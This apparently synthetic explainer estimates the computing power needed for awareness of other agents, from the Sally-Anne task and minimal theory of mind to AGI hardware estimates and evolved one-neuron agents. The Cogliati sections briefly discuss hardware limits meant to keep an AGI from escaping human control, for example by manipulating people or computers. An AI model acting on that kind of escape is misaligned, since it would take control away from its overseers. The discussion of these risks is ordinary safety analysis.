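# How much computing power does an AI need to be aware of other agents and respond to them?

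## What would count as being aware of other agents?

An animal or machine is aware of other agents if it can detect them, predict what they will do and adjust its behaviour to them. An agent here is anything, such as a wasp, a person or a trading program, that senses its surroundings and acts on them to achieve some outcome. Since the late 1970s, psychologists have studied the more demanding forms of this awareness as theory of mind, which means predicting others by representing what they want, know or believe.

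The computing power an AI needs to be aware of other agents depends on what "aware" means, because the word covers abilities that differ greatly in what a system must store and compute. Swerving away from an approaching object takes a sensor and a rule. Predicting that a colleague will go to the wrong room because nobody told her the meeting has moved requires some record of what she has and has not heard. Two people can therefore give correct estimates that differ by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) if one is thinking of the swerve and the other of the prediction.

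### Five levels

The five levels below sort these abilities by what a system has to represent. They are a provisional ordering for comparing how much computing power the abilities need, not a standard scale from psychology, and other divisions could also be reasonable.

| Level | What the system does | Everyday example | A possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reaction | Changes its behaviour when another agent approaches or moves | A fly takes off as a hand comes down | Compare its behaviour with the other agent present and absent |
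| 2. Recognition | Tells agents from objects, or one agent from another, and treats them differently | A dog greets its owner and barks at a stranger | Present a familiar and an unfamiliar individual that act alike |
| 3. Knowledge tracking | Notes what another agent has or has not perceived, and uses it | A driver slows down because a pedestrian has not looked up | Hide food in or out of a rival's sight and see when the subject goes for it |
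| 4. Belief attribution | Predicts what another agent will do because of a false belief | A woman who has moved the car keys expects her husband to try the old hook | The Sally-Anne task, described below |
| 5. Nested beliefs | Predicts from what one agent believes about another's beliefs | A man planning a surprise party wonders whether his wife thinks he has forgotten her birthday | The Sally-Anne task with Sally secretly watching: where does Anne think Sally will look? |

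Tracking knowledge means tracking which facts another agent has or lacks. Attributing beliefs requires more, because the system must reason from the other agent's view of the world even when it takes that view to be wrong. Beliefs can also be nested, so "she thinks" is first order and "she thinks that he thinks" is second order. A system can have a higher level of awareness without having the lower ones. For example, a chatbot can answer questions about false beliefs but have no way to detect that someone has walked into the room.

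### The Sally-Anne task

The usual test for level 4 is the false-belief task, in which the subject must predict where someone will look for an object that was moved without their knowledge. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced it with a puppet play in 1983. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith gave the best-known version to autistic children and two comparison groups for their 1985 paper, *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*

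A child watches two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket. A child who considers only where they themselves know the marble is will say the box. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning, because a child who has misunderstood or forgotten the story could get the question about Sally wrong for reasons unrelated to beliefs.

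To answer correctly, the child has to track both where the marble is, which changes when Anne moves it, and where Sally thinks it is, which must remain unchanged while Sally is out of the room. The child then has to answer based on Sally's belief rather than her own. Most children begin to pass spoken versions of the test between the ages of three and five.

Failure on the Sally-Anne test could still come from difficulty keeping track of old and new locations rather than difficulty understanding minds. The Transmitter's article *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a control that Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990. Sally takes a Polaroid photograph of the ball in its first place, Anne moves the ball, and the child must say where the ball will be in the picture. The photograph is out of date, just as Sally's belief is, but the child doesn't have to reason about anyone's thoughts. A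 child, an animal or a program that passes the photograph test but fails the Sally-Anne test has a problem specific to beliefs.

Variations on the Sally-Anne story have also become the standard test of theory of mind in language models. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) argues that a system must first decide whether to think about other minds, and how deeply, and then work out what those minds contain. It objects that the wording of these tests makes the first decision for the model. The researchers gave three models questions from two hard benchmarks and asked only what order of belief each question required. GPT-4o was nearly perfect and GPT-4o-mini did well, while the older GPT-3.5-turbo struggled. For the better models, then, the questions made the required depth plain, and the benchmarks measured the reasoning that came after. A good score doesn't show whether a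 model would consider anyone's beliefs unprompted, which is a large part of what people ordinarily mean by awareness. The first decision also affects how much computing power a system uses, since thinking about other minds takes time and resources, and an efficient system would do it only when it is useful.

### Minimal theory of mind

A child who passes the Sally-Anne task seems to have the concept of a belief, a state of Sally's that represents the world and can be wrong. In *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* (2013), the philosopher Stephen Butterfill and the psychologist Ian Apperly think that something simpler could be enough. They start with a woman who has never heard of toxins but avoids many of them by refusing food that smells foul. She tracks toxicity, within limits, by representing odour. They ask whether someone could track beliefs in a similar way, by representing something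 simpler than belief.

Their proposal rests on two relations. An agent *encounters* an object when the object is in its field, which means roughly that it is near enough, well enough lit and not behind anything opaque. An agent *registers* an object at a location when it most recently encountered the object there. A registration is correct if the object is still in that place and incorrect if it is not. Four principles connect these relations to action:

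1. Bodily movements form units, and each unit has a goal, the outcome that the movements serve to bring about.
2. An agent cannot act on a particular object unless it has encountered that object.
3. An agent's action on an object succeeds only if the agent registers the object correctly.
4. An agent acts as if the object were where it registers it.

A 2001 experiment by Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello shows what each principle adds. A low-ranking chimpanzee watched an experimenter hide food that a dominant rival might also want. The low-ranking animal went for the food more often when a barrier had blocked the rival's view of the hiding than when the rival had seen everything. The second principle is enough to explain this, because the rival had never encountered the food and so could not go after it. In another condition, the rival saw the food being hidden, but its view was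 blocked when the experimenter then moved the food to a new place. The low-ranking chimpanzees again went for the food more often, although the second principle gives no reason to expect a difference once the rival has encountered the food. An observer using the third principle would expect the rival to fail to find it.

An observer using the third principle can predict that the rival will fail, but not where it will go. The fourth principle lets the observer predict the location too, which is enough to solve the Sally-Anne task. Sally last encountered the marble in the basket, so she registers it there and will act as if it were there. The observer predicts this from a relation between Sally, the marble and the basket, without representing Sally as representing anything. Butterfill and Apperly are describing what a creature could represent that would let it succeed, and do not claim that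 chimpanzees or infants work this way.

Such a record is small and has few rules, which should keep hardware requirements low. Full beliefs can contain other beliefs and interact with desires and further beliefs in ways that nobody has codified. Apperly made the point about machines in a discussion of the paper on a philosophy blog, Brains' *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly's "How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind"*. Working out what someone believes usually means finding the best explanation for what they do, and there is no principled limit to the information that might be relevant. Apperly hoped that minimal theory of mind would make a simple version tractable for a computer, but he admitted that the paper had not specified the simplifying assumptions a working program would need.

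The simplicity of minimal theory of mind limits what it can represent, and this limit makes the theory testable. Suppose Charly and Samantha are the same woman, but Mitch does not know it. He can believe that Charly is in Baltimore without believing that Samantha is. Registration cannot capture this difference because it relates Mitch to the woman herself, not to his way of thinking of her. An observer with only minimal theory of mind should therefore be baffled when Mitch keeps looking for Samantha after finding Charly.

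*False belief attribution in toddlers* (Grazzani, Conte and Datteri, 2026) reports the first published version of a test that Butterfill and Apperly designed around this limit. A toddler and an adult actor sat on opposite sides of a table with a screen between them. A puppet with a granny's face on one side and a wolf's on the other went behind the screen, came out and left. In the false-belief condition, the puppet turned round where only the toddler could see. The actor saw a wolf go in and a granny come out, so had reason to think a wolf was still there. In the true-belief condition, the puppet turned in full view of both. The actor then reached behind the screen. A child who understands how things looked to the actor should find the reach odd only in the true-belief condition, and should therefore look at it longer in that condition than in the other. The 50 toddlers, aged 20 to 24 months,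 did not look significantly longer.

Minimal theory of mind predicts this result for children of this age, but toddlers who had lost track of the puppet would probably produce it too, so it is weak support for the theory. Cognition and Culture's *Another look at the two-systems model of mindreading* raises a similar worry about an earlier experiment, in which an agent mistook a picture of a rabbit for a duck and only 37% of adults looked first at the food he would choose. The adults had less than two seconds to solve an awkward left-right puzzle, so they may have looked in the wrong place for reasons unrelated to belief.

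### Is it behaviour-reading, or belief after all?

Critics have attacked the proposal from opposite directions. Spaulding, in *Commentary on "How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind"*, argues that it differs too little from behaviour-reading, the use of rules such as "people look for objects where they last left them". A theorist who thinks infants and animals have only such rules could consistently accept all four principles, because the principles mention agents, objects and places but nothing mental.

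In *Commentary on Butterfill and Apperly's "How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind?"*, Zawidzki doubts that a creature can track beliefs without representing them. On the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory, an inner state represents whatever it helps the organism keep track of to meet its needs. The woman who sniffs her food would then already represent toxicity, and a creature that benefits from tracking beliefs would likewise represent beliefs. Zawidzki also thinks that even a child who passed the puppet test could have done so in a simpler way, by treating the two faces as two objects stuck together and the actor as someone who hadn't registered that they were joined.

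Butterfill and Apperly answer that registration has a distinct role, linking what an agent has encountered to what it does next. Like a belief, it has causes and effects and can be right or wrong. It is not a full belief because it cannot be about things that never existed, cannot contain further beliefs and does not combine freely with other states. In the symposium, Butterfill conceded that playing an intermediate role is not enough to make a state mental, and that the paper should not have denied outright that registrations are representations. But he held that the competing accounts still predict different mistakes, which experiments can look for, and that it matters little which states we call "mental".

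Some evidence counts against simple behaviour rules, at least in human adults. People are slower and make more errors when counting the discs they can see on a wall if a figure in the scene can see a different number, even though they have no reason to consider the figure. A commenter on the blog suggested that the figure's gaze merely draws attention to one side. Apperly replied that a stick with one yellow side, which could have drawn attention in the same way, had no such effect.

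The evidence from infants has weakened since 2013, leaving it unsettled what they represent. Butterfill and Apperly had cited a 2007 experiment in which two-year-olds seemed to look ahead to where a mistaken person would search. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021) failed to reproduce the finding and concluded that the method does not reliably get children to predict actions at all. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, a study across several laboratories, tested only level 3, which is distinguishing a knowledgeable agent from an ignorant one. The glances of 703 adults showed this distinction, but those of 521 toddlers did not show it as predicted.

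A machine's designer can leave that dispute to psychologists, because the four principles give the right answer to the Sally-Anne task whether or not any child uses them. The computing power needed to apply them depends on what the machine stores and updates, whatever philosophers call it. Level 4 therefore includes any system that can predict action from a false belief, whether it does so by registration or by something richer. Tests involving mistakes about identity could show which of the two a system uses.

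"Awareness" here means only what the tests for all five levels measure, which is what a system detects, predicts and does. Whether the system has conscious experience is a separate question. A robot could keep a perfect record of who last saw what and where, and that would not settle whether the robot is conscious. An animal might feel pain without understanding what its neighbours know.

### The resources to count

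Most of the machines discussed here are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Running one takes several resources, any of which can be the limit. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these a machine performs per second. Memory, measured in bytes, must hold the parameters and whatever the system is keeping track of. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that the processor can fetch from that memory.

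A simple network with one million parameters needs about 2 million FLOP to predict another agent's next move, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. At ten predictions a second, that is 20 million FLOP/s. The parameters fill 2 megabytes of memory at two bytes each, and if the processor fetches all of them for every prediction, it needs a memory bandwidth of 20 megabytes per second. A microcontroller, the kind of chip that runs a washing machine, can often do the arithmetic, but many have too little memory. With a billion parameters, these requirements all grow a thousandfold. A laptop can easily do 20 billion FLOP/s, but fetching 20 gigabytes per second uses much of its memory bandwidth. For large networks that make one prediction at a time, bandwidth is often a tighter limit than arithmetic.

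These figures are for running a finished network. Training is the earlier process of finding the parameters. The network makes a prediction, and a program compares it with what happened and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. As a rule of thumb, this takes about three times the arithmetic of a prediction alone, or 6 million FLOP per example for the million-parameter network. Training on 100 million examples would therefore take 600 trillion FLOP. A chip with only the 20 million FLOP/s needed for running the network would take almost a year, even if it had enough memory. A graphics card working at 10 trillion FLOP/s would take one minute. Because a small device can run a network that it could never practically have trained, an estimate of the smallest sufficient machine is of little use unless it is clear whether the estimate covers training.

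## Who thinks a small machine would be enough, and who thinks a large one is needed?

Estimates of the hardware an advanced AI would need range from a 1982 computer chip to a supercomputer. Nearly all of them are for human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do the range of intellectual work that people do, which is much more demanding than awareness of other agents. A machine with AGI would have to be good at social awareness, because teaching, negotiating and managing all involve working out what others know and believe. Each estimate, if it is right, therefore sets an upper limit on the computing power needed for social awareness. The estimates don't set a lower limit, because a computer far too small to do a scientist's job might still keep track of who has seen what.

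### The case for a small machine

The lowest estimate comes from a written conversation in late 2021 between Richard Ngo, who worked on AI governance, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Ngo asked how much better algorithms alone could improve what existing hardware can do, and mentioned an OpenAI estimate of a 44-fold improvement in seven years. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence could probably run human-equivalent intelligence at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, though perhaps with worse fine motor control. He thought human programmers might manage it on a home computer from 1995 after something like a hundred or a thousand years of work.

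Yudkowsky gave no calculation for either machine. When Ngo asked what this implied for the efficiency trend, he said that making one algorithm faster often gains little compared with switching to a different one. A 90 MHz Pentium from 1995 does at most about 90 million FLOP/s. If the first working AGI needed 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and the trend of a 44-fold saving every seven years continued, AGI could run on the Pentium in just under 40 years. But OpenAI measured only the training of image-recognition networks, and seven years of data are weak support for a 40-year forecast.

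Yudkowsky distrusts estimates that start from the brain. He compared them to estimating an AI's power consumption from a person's, when so many different steps lie behind each number that one is almost useless for predicting the other. Elsewhere he has argued that a well-designed mind should need fewer operations than a brain. Most neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain must do many things at once. A fast chip can imitate a thousand slow units by doing their work in turn, but those units can't speed up a calculation in which each step depends on the one before. This is a good reason to expect some saving, but it doesn't show that the saving could reach a factor of a million, which the 1995 computer would require even if the brain did only 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

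Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, could find no written justification for Yudkowsky's figures. Byrnes also expects a small machine to be enough, giving a 75% chance that a gaming PC of 2023 could run AGI, but he thinks a 286 is too little. He repeats another commenter's objection that a program has to do at least a few operations on every pixel of every frame to see in real time. Video of 640 by 480 pixels at 30 frames a second contains about 9 million pixels per second. Common versions of the 286 ran at 6 to 12 million clock cycles a second and needed at least two cycles for each instruction, so they could execute at most 6 million instructions a second, which is less than one per pixel.

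That objection assumes sharp video. At 64 by 64 pixels and ten frames a second, video has only 41,000 pixels per second, and a 286 could do twenty or more operations on each. The picture would be too coarse for reading or sewing, but good enough for noticing someone walking into a room.

Byrnes himself objects that a 286 can address at most 16 MB of memory. He suspects that the world is too complicated for 16 MB of stored knowledge to support human-level work, and the chip is too slow to work out the missing knowledge each time it is needed. Byrnes calls this a hunch, but it is harder to overcome than the objection about vision, because no algorithm can store more independent facts than the memory can hold. The objection is weaker for social awareness, which may need only facts about nearby agents and objects.

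Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a less extreme case in a 2018 interview that Byrnes quotes. He said that playing chess better than any human takes a brain "very much smaller than an insect brain", though people once thought chess drew on all of human intelligence. Human brains evolved for such different tasks that most of their capacity is wasted on chess. Science makes better use of the brain, but Christiano thought it unclear how much better. He thought an AI only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, could conceivably outcompete people at both. By his rough estimate, a primate brain has about ten times the computing power of a crow's, and a human brain has about ten times that of a primate's, so this AI would need about a hundredth of a human brain's computing power.

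Byrnes checked the comparison with insects. He thinks a network like AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, can beat any human with fewer than 50 million parameters. A honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses, the connections between neurons. The network therefore has about a twentieth as many parameters as the bee has synapses, but how they compare in arithmetic is less clear. The network applies most of its parameters at each of the board's 64 squares, so evaluating one position can take about 6 billion FLOP, and the program evaluates many positions before it moves.

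Chess is also a poor guide to how much computing power social awareness needs. Christiano named reasoning about social situations as one of the things human brains did evolve to do well. If he is right, a program designed for social reasoning would save less computing power relative to the brain than a program designed for chess does.

### Cogliati's ladder of machines

In *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, Joshua Cogliati asks which computers are too small to be dangerous. Engineers can handle uranium safely because they understand the conditions that start a chain reaction. Cogliati wanted a similar rule for computers, one that would use a machine's design, speed, memory and running time to determine whether any program could turn it into an AGI. He imagines a damaged alien probe drifting into the solar system with programs nobody understands, and asks how powerful a computer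 people could safely run them on. Such a limit is very hard to prove because it has to hold for programs that no human has thought of. Without a rule, he used his judgement to place five machines on a scale.

| Machine | FLOP/s | Memory | Cogliati's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64, a home computer of the 1980s | 25 thousand (2.5 × 10⁴) | 64 KiB | Almost certainly safe on its own |
| Cray-1, a supercomputer of 1975 | 160 million (1.6 × 10⁸) | 8 MiB | Probably safe |
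| Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap single-board computer | 13.5 billion (1.35 × 10¹⁰) | 4 GiB | Unknown, but thousands linked together are probably dangerous |
| Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer of 2011 | 80 trillion (8 × 10¹³) | 16 TiB | Probably dangerous |
| One of the ten fastest supercomputers of 2023 | 60 quadrillion (6 × 10¹⁶) | 1,000 TiB | Almost certainly dangerous |

A KiB is 1,024 bytes, and a MiB, GiB and TiB are roughly a million, a billion and a trillion bytes. The bottom and top machines in Cogliati's range of uncertainty differ in speed by a factor of 2.4 trillion.

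His verdict on the Cray-1 is based on experience. Desktop computers have matched it since the late 1990s, and no programmer has produced an AGI on one. He estimates that a fruit fly's brain, with about 100,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, has similar memory to a Cray-1 and arguably more computing power, yet evolution did not make the fly generally intelligent. An AGI program for such a machine could still exist but take Yudkowsky's hundred or thousand years to find. Social awareness may also need less than general intelligence does, since fruit flies court mates and dodge predators.

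The verdict on Watson seems to contain a mistake. Cogliati suspected that LaMDA, a Google chatbot model with 137 billion parameters, was close to an AGI. He estimated that training it took 57.7 days at 123 trillion FLOP/s, which was the speed of only one of the 1,024 chips Google used. By his figures, Watson could do the same training in under a year. But GPT-3, a model of similar size, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, roughly 500 times what his figures imply for LaMDA. Watson would have needed more than a century to train LaMDA, although it had ample memory to run the finished model and could have produced text faster than anyone could read it.

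For the top supercomputers, Cogliati relied on the futurist Ray Kurzweil's estimate that the brain does 20 quadrillion calculations a second. On that estimate, a machine three times as fast, running more efficient algorithms than the brain's, should be more intelligent than a person. Cogliati admits that the estimate is a conjecture until someone has emulated a brain.

In 2025 he restated his limits in terms of storage. He judged 64 KiB definitely small enough to prevent an AGI that could gain independence from people, and 2 MiB very likely small enough. A million-parameter network like the one in the earlier estimate would just fit within 2 MiB, so a limit meant to prevent AGI would still allow simple programs that predict what other agents do.

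### Does awareness of others need a vocabulary?

Cogliati's argument for the 64 KiB limit is mainly about language. An AGI could escape human control by manipulating people, its physical surroundings or other computers. He thinks manipulating people probably takes some fluency, and a typical vocabulary of 20,000 words does not fit in 64 KiB without compression. Even a plain list of 10,000 common English words takes 75,880 bytes, more than the 65,536 bytes in 64 KiB. Storing meanings takes far more room, because language programs often represent each word's meaning as a list of at least 100 numbers. Even at one byte per number, 512 KiB would hold only about 5,000 words. He makes a similar argument about physical surroundings, since a simulation of just 1,000 molecules, at 72 bytes each, would also overflow the Commodore's memory.

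The vocabulary argument is weakest in assuming that words are stored "without compression". Fitting 20,000 words into 64 KiB would leave about three bytes for each. That is feasible for an alphabetical list, where neighbouring words share their beginnings, but it leaves no room for meanings or for the program itself. The conclusion therefore looks right for fluent conversation on any subject. Conversation on a narrow subject takes much less. SHRDLU, a program from around 1970 that discussed and moved toy blocks, knew fewer than 500 words, and Cogliati estimates that it would fit in 512 KiB. The Sally-Anne story can be told with a few dozen words.

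Awareness of other agents does not require words. The chimpanzees that went for food when a rival had not seen it hidden used none, and Butterfill and Apperly's four principles involve only agents, goals, objects and places. A table of where each of ten agents last saw each of a hundred objects takes 1,000 bytes, at one byte per location. A Commodore 64 could store that table, update it whenever someone looked at something, and predict that Sally will go to the basket. But someone would have to enter who was looking at what, because extracting that from a camera image is much harder than updating the table.

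A machine needs to understand language when the beliefs it tracks come from words. For example, a colleague may go to the wrong room because she missed an email, and a machine has to understand the email to predict this. Many human beliefs about plans, prices and other people also come from words. Cogliati's argument therefore applies to an AI that has to follow office life, but not to one that only has to track who has seen the marble.

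### The case for a large machine

Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a much higher estimate. In January 2023 the median of 108 forecasters was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, five times the speed of the top machine on Cogliati's ladder. They were answering *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?*, a question Anthony Aguirre posted in March 2019, which asks how much computing power would match human intelligence at a comparable speed. The question assumes that by 2075 there will be a brain emulation, an AI that passes a demanding Turing test (convincing judges in conversation that it is human) or some other system on a par with people. A published estimate accurate to within a factor of five will settle it.

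The figure has since come down. By late 2025 the same question, now listed as Metaculus' *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability ...* (2019), stood at 9.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s with 127 forecasters. In 2024, when the median was 1.6 × 10¹⁷, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that the answer would lie between 6.8 × 10¹⁴ and 4.3 × 10¹⁹, a range of nearly five orders of magnitude. The forecasters as a group lean towards large machines, but the 2024 forecast also gave a 7% chance to answers below 10¹² FLOP/s, which a single graphics card can easily exceed.

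Few of them explain their numbers. In the comments, Byrnes found one specific argument for such a high figure, from Aguirre. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, called the Landauer limit, and Aguirre would be surprised if evolution had not brought neurons within a couple of orders of magnitude of it. The brain's 20 watts would then be enough for an enormous amount of computation. Byrnes replies that neurons spend much of their energy carrying signals, which computes nothing. Going by energy alone, a single firing of a neuron could count as millions of FLOP of necessary work, which he finds hard to believe.

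Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, observed that AI programs tend to improve at the same pace as the computers researchers use. If so, clever programming has not substituted for faster hardware in the past, and there is little reason to expect much from a 286. But Moravec also predicted that cheap computers would match the brain in the 2020s.

The most visible evidence that a large machine is needed is that the strongest AI systems of late 2026 run in data centres. Their developers have every reason to cut costs but have still not fitted these systems onto a home computer. However, a data centre serves huge numbers of people at once and may also train new models, so its size is a poor guide to what one running copy needs. Cogliati's figures for LaMDA are a better guide. At four bytes per parameter, the model would fill the memory of 23 RTX 4090s, high-end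 gaming graphics cards with 24 GB each. At half a byte per parameter, a compression now common on home computers, it would fit on three. LaMDA is much weaker than the best models of 2026, but the example shows how far compression can shrink the machine without reducing the number of parameters.

Proposals for regulation also tend to assume a large machine. MIRI has suggested restricting hardware that can do 15,840 trillion FLOP/s or more, about the speed of sixteen Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. In *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* (2026), Cogliati objects that he, Yudkowsky and Byrnes all think an AGI could probably run on a current high-end PC or something smaller. He suspects MIRI chose its limit to prevent superintelligence rather than AGI. All three men worry about AGI escaping control, and nobody has tested their estimates by building an AGI.

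### What the two sides disagree about

The disagreement is partly about which ability the machine should have. Byrnes means an AI that could invent new science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, a higher standard than the one in the Metaculus question. Yet his estimate is more than three orders of magnitude lower, so the standard alone cannot explain the difference. The choice of ability matters more when someone applies either figure to social awareness, because a forecaster who expects AGI to need 10¹⁷ FLOP/s could consistently believe that a Commodore 64 can pass the Sally-Anne task.

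The larger disagreement is about how efficient algorithms will become. Byrnes suspects that the forecasters imagine larger versions of today's language models, with no important new ideas. His own estimate allows three years of improvement after people widely know how to build an AGI, the Metaculus figure allows five years after the first one appears, and Yudkowsky's allows a century or more. The same ambiguity came up in the comments on Cogliati's 2026 post. A critic assumed that the minimum hardware for an ethical AGI falls quickly as people learn how to build one, while Cogliati meant the least hardware that could ever be enough with any technology. He added that this minimum may be impossible to determine. Only a minimum based on current methods is useful for judging what a small computer can do today.

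People also differ on whether to count training. Yudkowsky's remarks, Byrnes's headline figure and the Metaculus question are all about running a finished system, whereas Cogliati judged Watson dangerous partly because he thought it could train one. By the corrected figures, Watson could run LaMDA but is more than a hundred times too slow to train it within a year.

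## How simple can a system be and still respond to another agent?

The simplest systems known to respond to another agent need less computing power than a Commodore 64. They include robots controlled by two vacuum tubes and simulated creatures with a single artificial neuron. These systems reach level 1, reaction. Slightly larger ones get part of the way to level 2, because they treat a live partner differently from an object, or one opponent differently from another. Most of them have sensors that give them very little to process, which reduces the computing power they need but also makes them easy to fool.

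### Walter's tortoises

In 1948 and 1949 the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built two small wheeled robots, Elmer and Elsie, to find out how much behaviour a very simple nervous system could produce. Each "tortoise" had a light sensor, a touch sensor, a driving motor and a steering motor. According to Nautilus' *The Tortoises That Inspired Modern Robotics*, each tortoise's brain was a pair of vacuum tubes, which Walter equated with neurons. The tortoises could find their way to a recharging station when their batteries ran low.

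The tortoises also responded to each other, because each carried a small lamp. Joost Rekveld's *The Design of M. Speculatrix* explains the circuit. A tortoise kept its lamp on while it scanned for light. When it detected a moderate light, a relay (an electrically operated switch) stopped the scanning, turned the driving motor to full power and switched off the lamp. In front of a mirror, the tortoise detected its own lamp's reflection, which switched the lamp off. The reflection then vanished, so the relay switched back and the lamp came on again. Two tortoises that met could each steer towards the other's lamp, but each switched off its own lamp when it detected the other's.

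Walter described the robot at the mirror as flickering and jigging "like a clumsy Narcissus". Futility Closet's *Animal Behavior* (2015) quotes his view that such behaviour in an animal "might be accepted as evidence of some degree of self-awareness". He believed a tortoise danced this way only when it was reacting to itself, although Cyberneticzoo's *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance* points out that the drawing in his Scientific American article looks nothing like the regular back-and-forth movement. Even if Walter was right, only an observer could have used the dance to tell a reflection from another tortoise, because the robot's circuit kept no record of what had made its lamp flicker.

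A program could imitate the circuit by comparing the light level with two thresholds and checking the touch sensor. Doing this 100 times a second would take a few hundred operations a second.

### Two agents with one neuron each

Walter designed his tortoises' circuit by hand, but Froese, Gershenson and Rosenblueth (2013), who were inspired by the tortoises, used artificial evolution to produce the controller in *The Dynamically Extended Mind*. They simulated two round agents on an empty plane. Each agent made a constant sound and had two sound sensors and two motors. Sound faded with the square of the distance, and an agent's own body muffled sounds from behind, so the difference between the two sensors' readings gave some information about direction.

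The controller was a continuous-time recurrent neural network, a kind of network whose neurons change gradually and can feed back into themselves. With only one neuron, its equation is:

τ · ds/dt = −s + w · σ(s + θ) + I, where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here *s* is the neuron's state and *I* is the input from the sound sensors. The time constant τ sets how slowly the state changes, *w* is the strength of the neuron's connection to itself, and θ is a fixed offset called the bias. The function σ turns the state into an output between 0 and 1, which sets how fast a motor runs and in which direction. Because *s* takes time to change, the output depends on recent sounds as well as current ones.

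Evolution started with 100 random sets of parameters for a network of three neurons. The program put two copies of each network into the arena for ten trials of 300 time units, with new starting positions each time. It scored the network on how much closer together the copies stayed than they were at the start, and gave extra weight to the worst trials so that a network could not score well by succeeding only from easy positions. Networks with higher scores left more offspring, each with small random changes. Good behaviour usually appeared within a few hundred generations.

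The researchers then cut the third neuron's connections and let the networks evolve for a few dozen more generations until they recovered. They did the same with the second neuron, which left one motor running at a constant speed. To their surprise, agents with one neuron each could still find each other by spiralling towards the stronger sound until they collided.

One update of the neuron and its motor takes about 20 operations, if calculating e⁻ˣ counts as about six. At 100 updates a second, this is about 2,000 FLOP/s, or a twelfth of a Commodore 64's 25,000 FLOP/s. The simulation used a more accurate method that evaluates the equation four times per step, which would still use about a third of the Commodore's capacity. The controller has fewer than ten parameters, so at four bytes each they fit in 40 bytes.

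Even one neuron is more than the task needs. Froese and colleagues note that agents with no internal state, whose motors depend only on the current input, can manage a variety of homing tasks. On its own, their one-neuron network always settles at a fixed value. When two agents interacted, the neuron's activity kept oscillating without ever repeating exactly, and tests showed that it was mildly chaotic. Chaos in a system like this requires at least three changing quantities, and the others came from the partner and the positions of the two bodies. When the researchers let the bodies pass through each other instead of colliding, the activity settled down again. Behaviour between two agents can therefore be more complex than either agent's program, and a physical robot gets this extra complexity without doing any more computing.

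### Telling a partner from its shadow

The one-neuron agents never had to tell a partner from a loudspeaker, because the partner was the only source of sound. An experiment called perceptual crossing, which Auvray, Lenay and Stewart devised for people, requires this kind of distinction. *Sensitivity to social contingency or stability of interaction* (Di Paolo, Rohde and Iizuka, 2007) describes the experiment and reports a simulation of it.

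Two blindfolded people each move a cursor left and right along an invisible line whose ends join to form a loop. A device touches a person's finger whenever their cursor crosses the other person's cursor, an object that never moves, or a "shadow" that copies the other person's movements from a fixed distance away. All three feel the same. The participants must click when they think they have found the other person.

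An agent that responded to any contact would get stuck on the fixed object. An agent that responded only to movement couldn't tell the partner from the shadow, which moves exactly as the partner does. The partner differs from the shadow only in that it can feel the contact and respond to it, so an agent that reliably ends up with the partner must be sensitive to that response in some way.

About 70% of people's clicks were correct, without any training. Yet on each contact they were as likely to click for the shadow as for the partner, so they could not tell the two apart by feel. They succeeded because they touched the partner more often. Roughly half of all contacts were with the partner, about 33% with the fixed object, and only about 15% with the shadow. People usually move back and forth over something they have touched, so two people who touch each other stay together. Someone who touches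 the other's shadow soon loses it, because the other person is still searching elsewhere and moves the shadow away.

Di Paolo and colleagues evolved simulated agents for the same task, using networks of up to 11 neurons. At first the agents stopped at whatever they touched. They began to search back and forth once the researchers added a short delay between touching something and sensing it. The agents quickly evolved to avoid the shadow, but avoiding the fixed object was harder. Two agents crossing back and forth meet at the same place each time, so each feels much like a fixed object to the other. The agents told a partner from a fixed object by the length of each contact, which is shorter when two agents are moving in opposite directions, so they could mistake a small enough fixed object for a partner.

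Two-month-old babies will interact with their mothers over live video but become distressed when the screen shows a recording of an earlier exchange. Some psychologists have explained this by an inborn ability to detect whether someone is responding. In a second simulation, Di Paolo and colleagues evolved an agent with ten neurons to stay with a live partner and avoid a recording of that partner. It succeeded without any separate mechanism for detecting responses. When the partner was live, each agent corrected for small errors in the other's timing, and the two stayed together. A recording could not make these corrections, so the errors grew until the agent drifted away. The babies' distress alone is therefore weak evidence for a complex mechanism, though the simulation doesn't show that babies work the same way as the agent.

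Even smaller networks can do the original task. In *The Dynamics of Social Interaction among Evolved Model Agents*, Merritt, Severino and Izquierdo removed the delay and ran some trials without the shadow or without the fixed object, because earlier agents had sometimes used these as landmarks. They ran evolution 100 times for each size of network. Three of the runs with two neurons produced a network that solved the task almost perfectly, as did 12 with three neurons and 19 with four. All three two-neuron networks also passed a much harder test with 36,000 starting positions. By the same count as before, two neurons need about 40 operations per update, or 4,000 FLOP/s. The ten-neuron agent would need about 36,000 FLOP/s, slightly more than a Commodore 64 can do.

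These agents had evolved with copies of themselves as partners. When Merritt and colleagues paired different four-neuron agents, the average score was 0.84, where 1 is perfect and two agents that could not detect each other would score 0.5. Most pairs either worked well or failed, so an agent that "recognises" copies of itself may not recognise an agent that moves differently.

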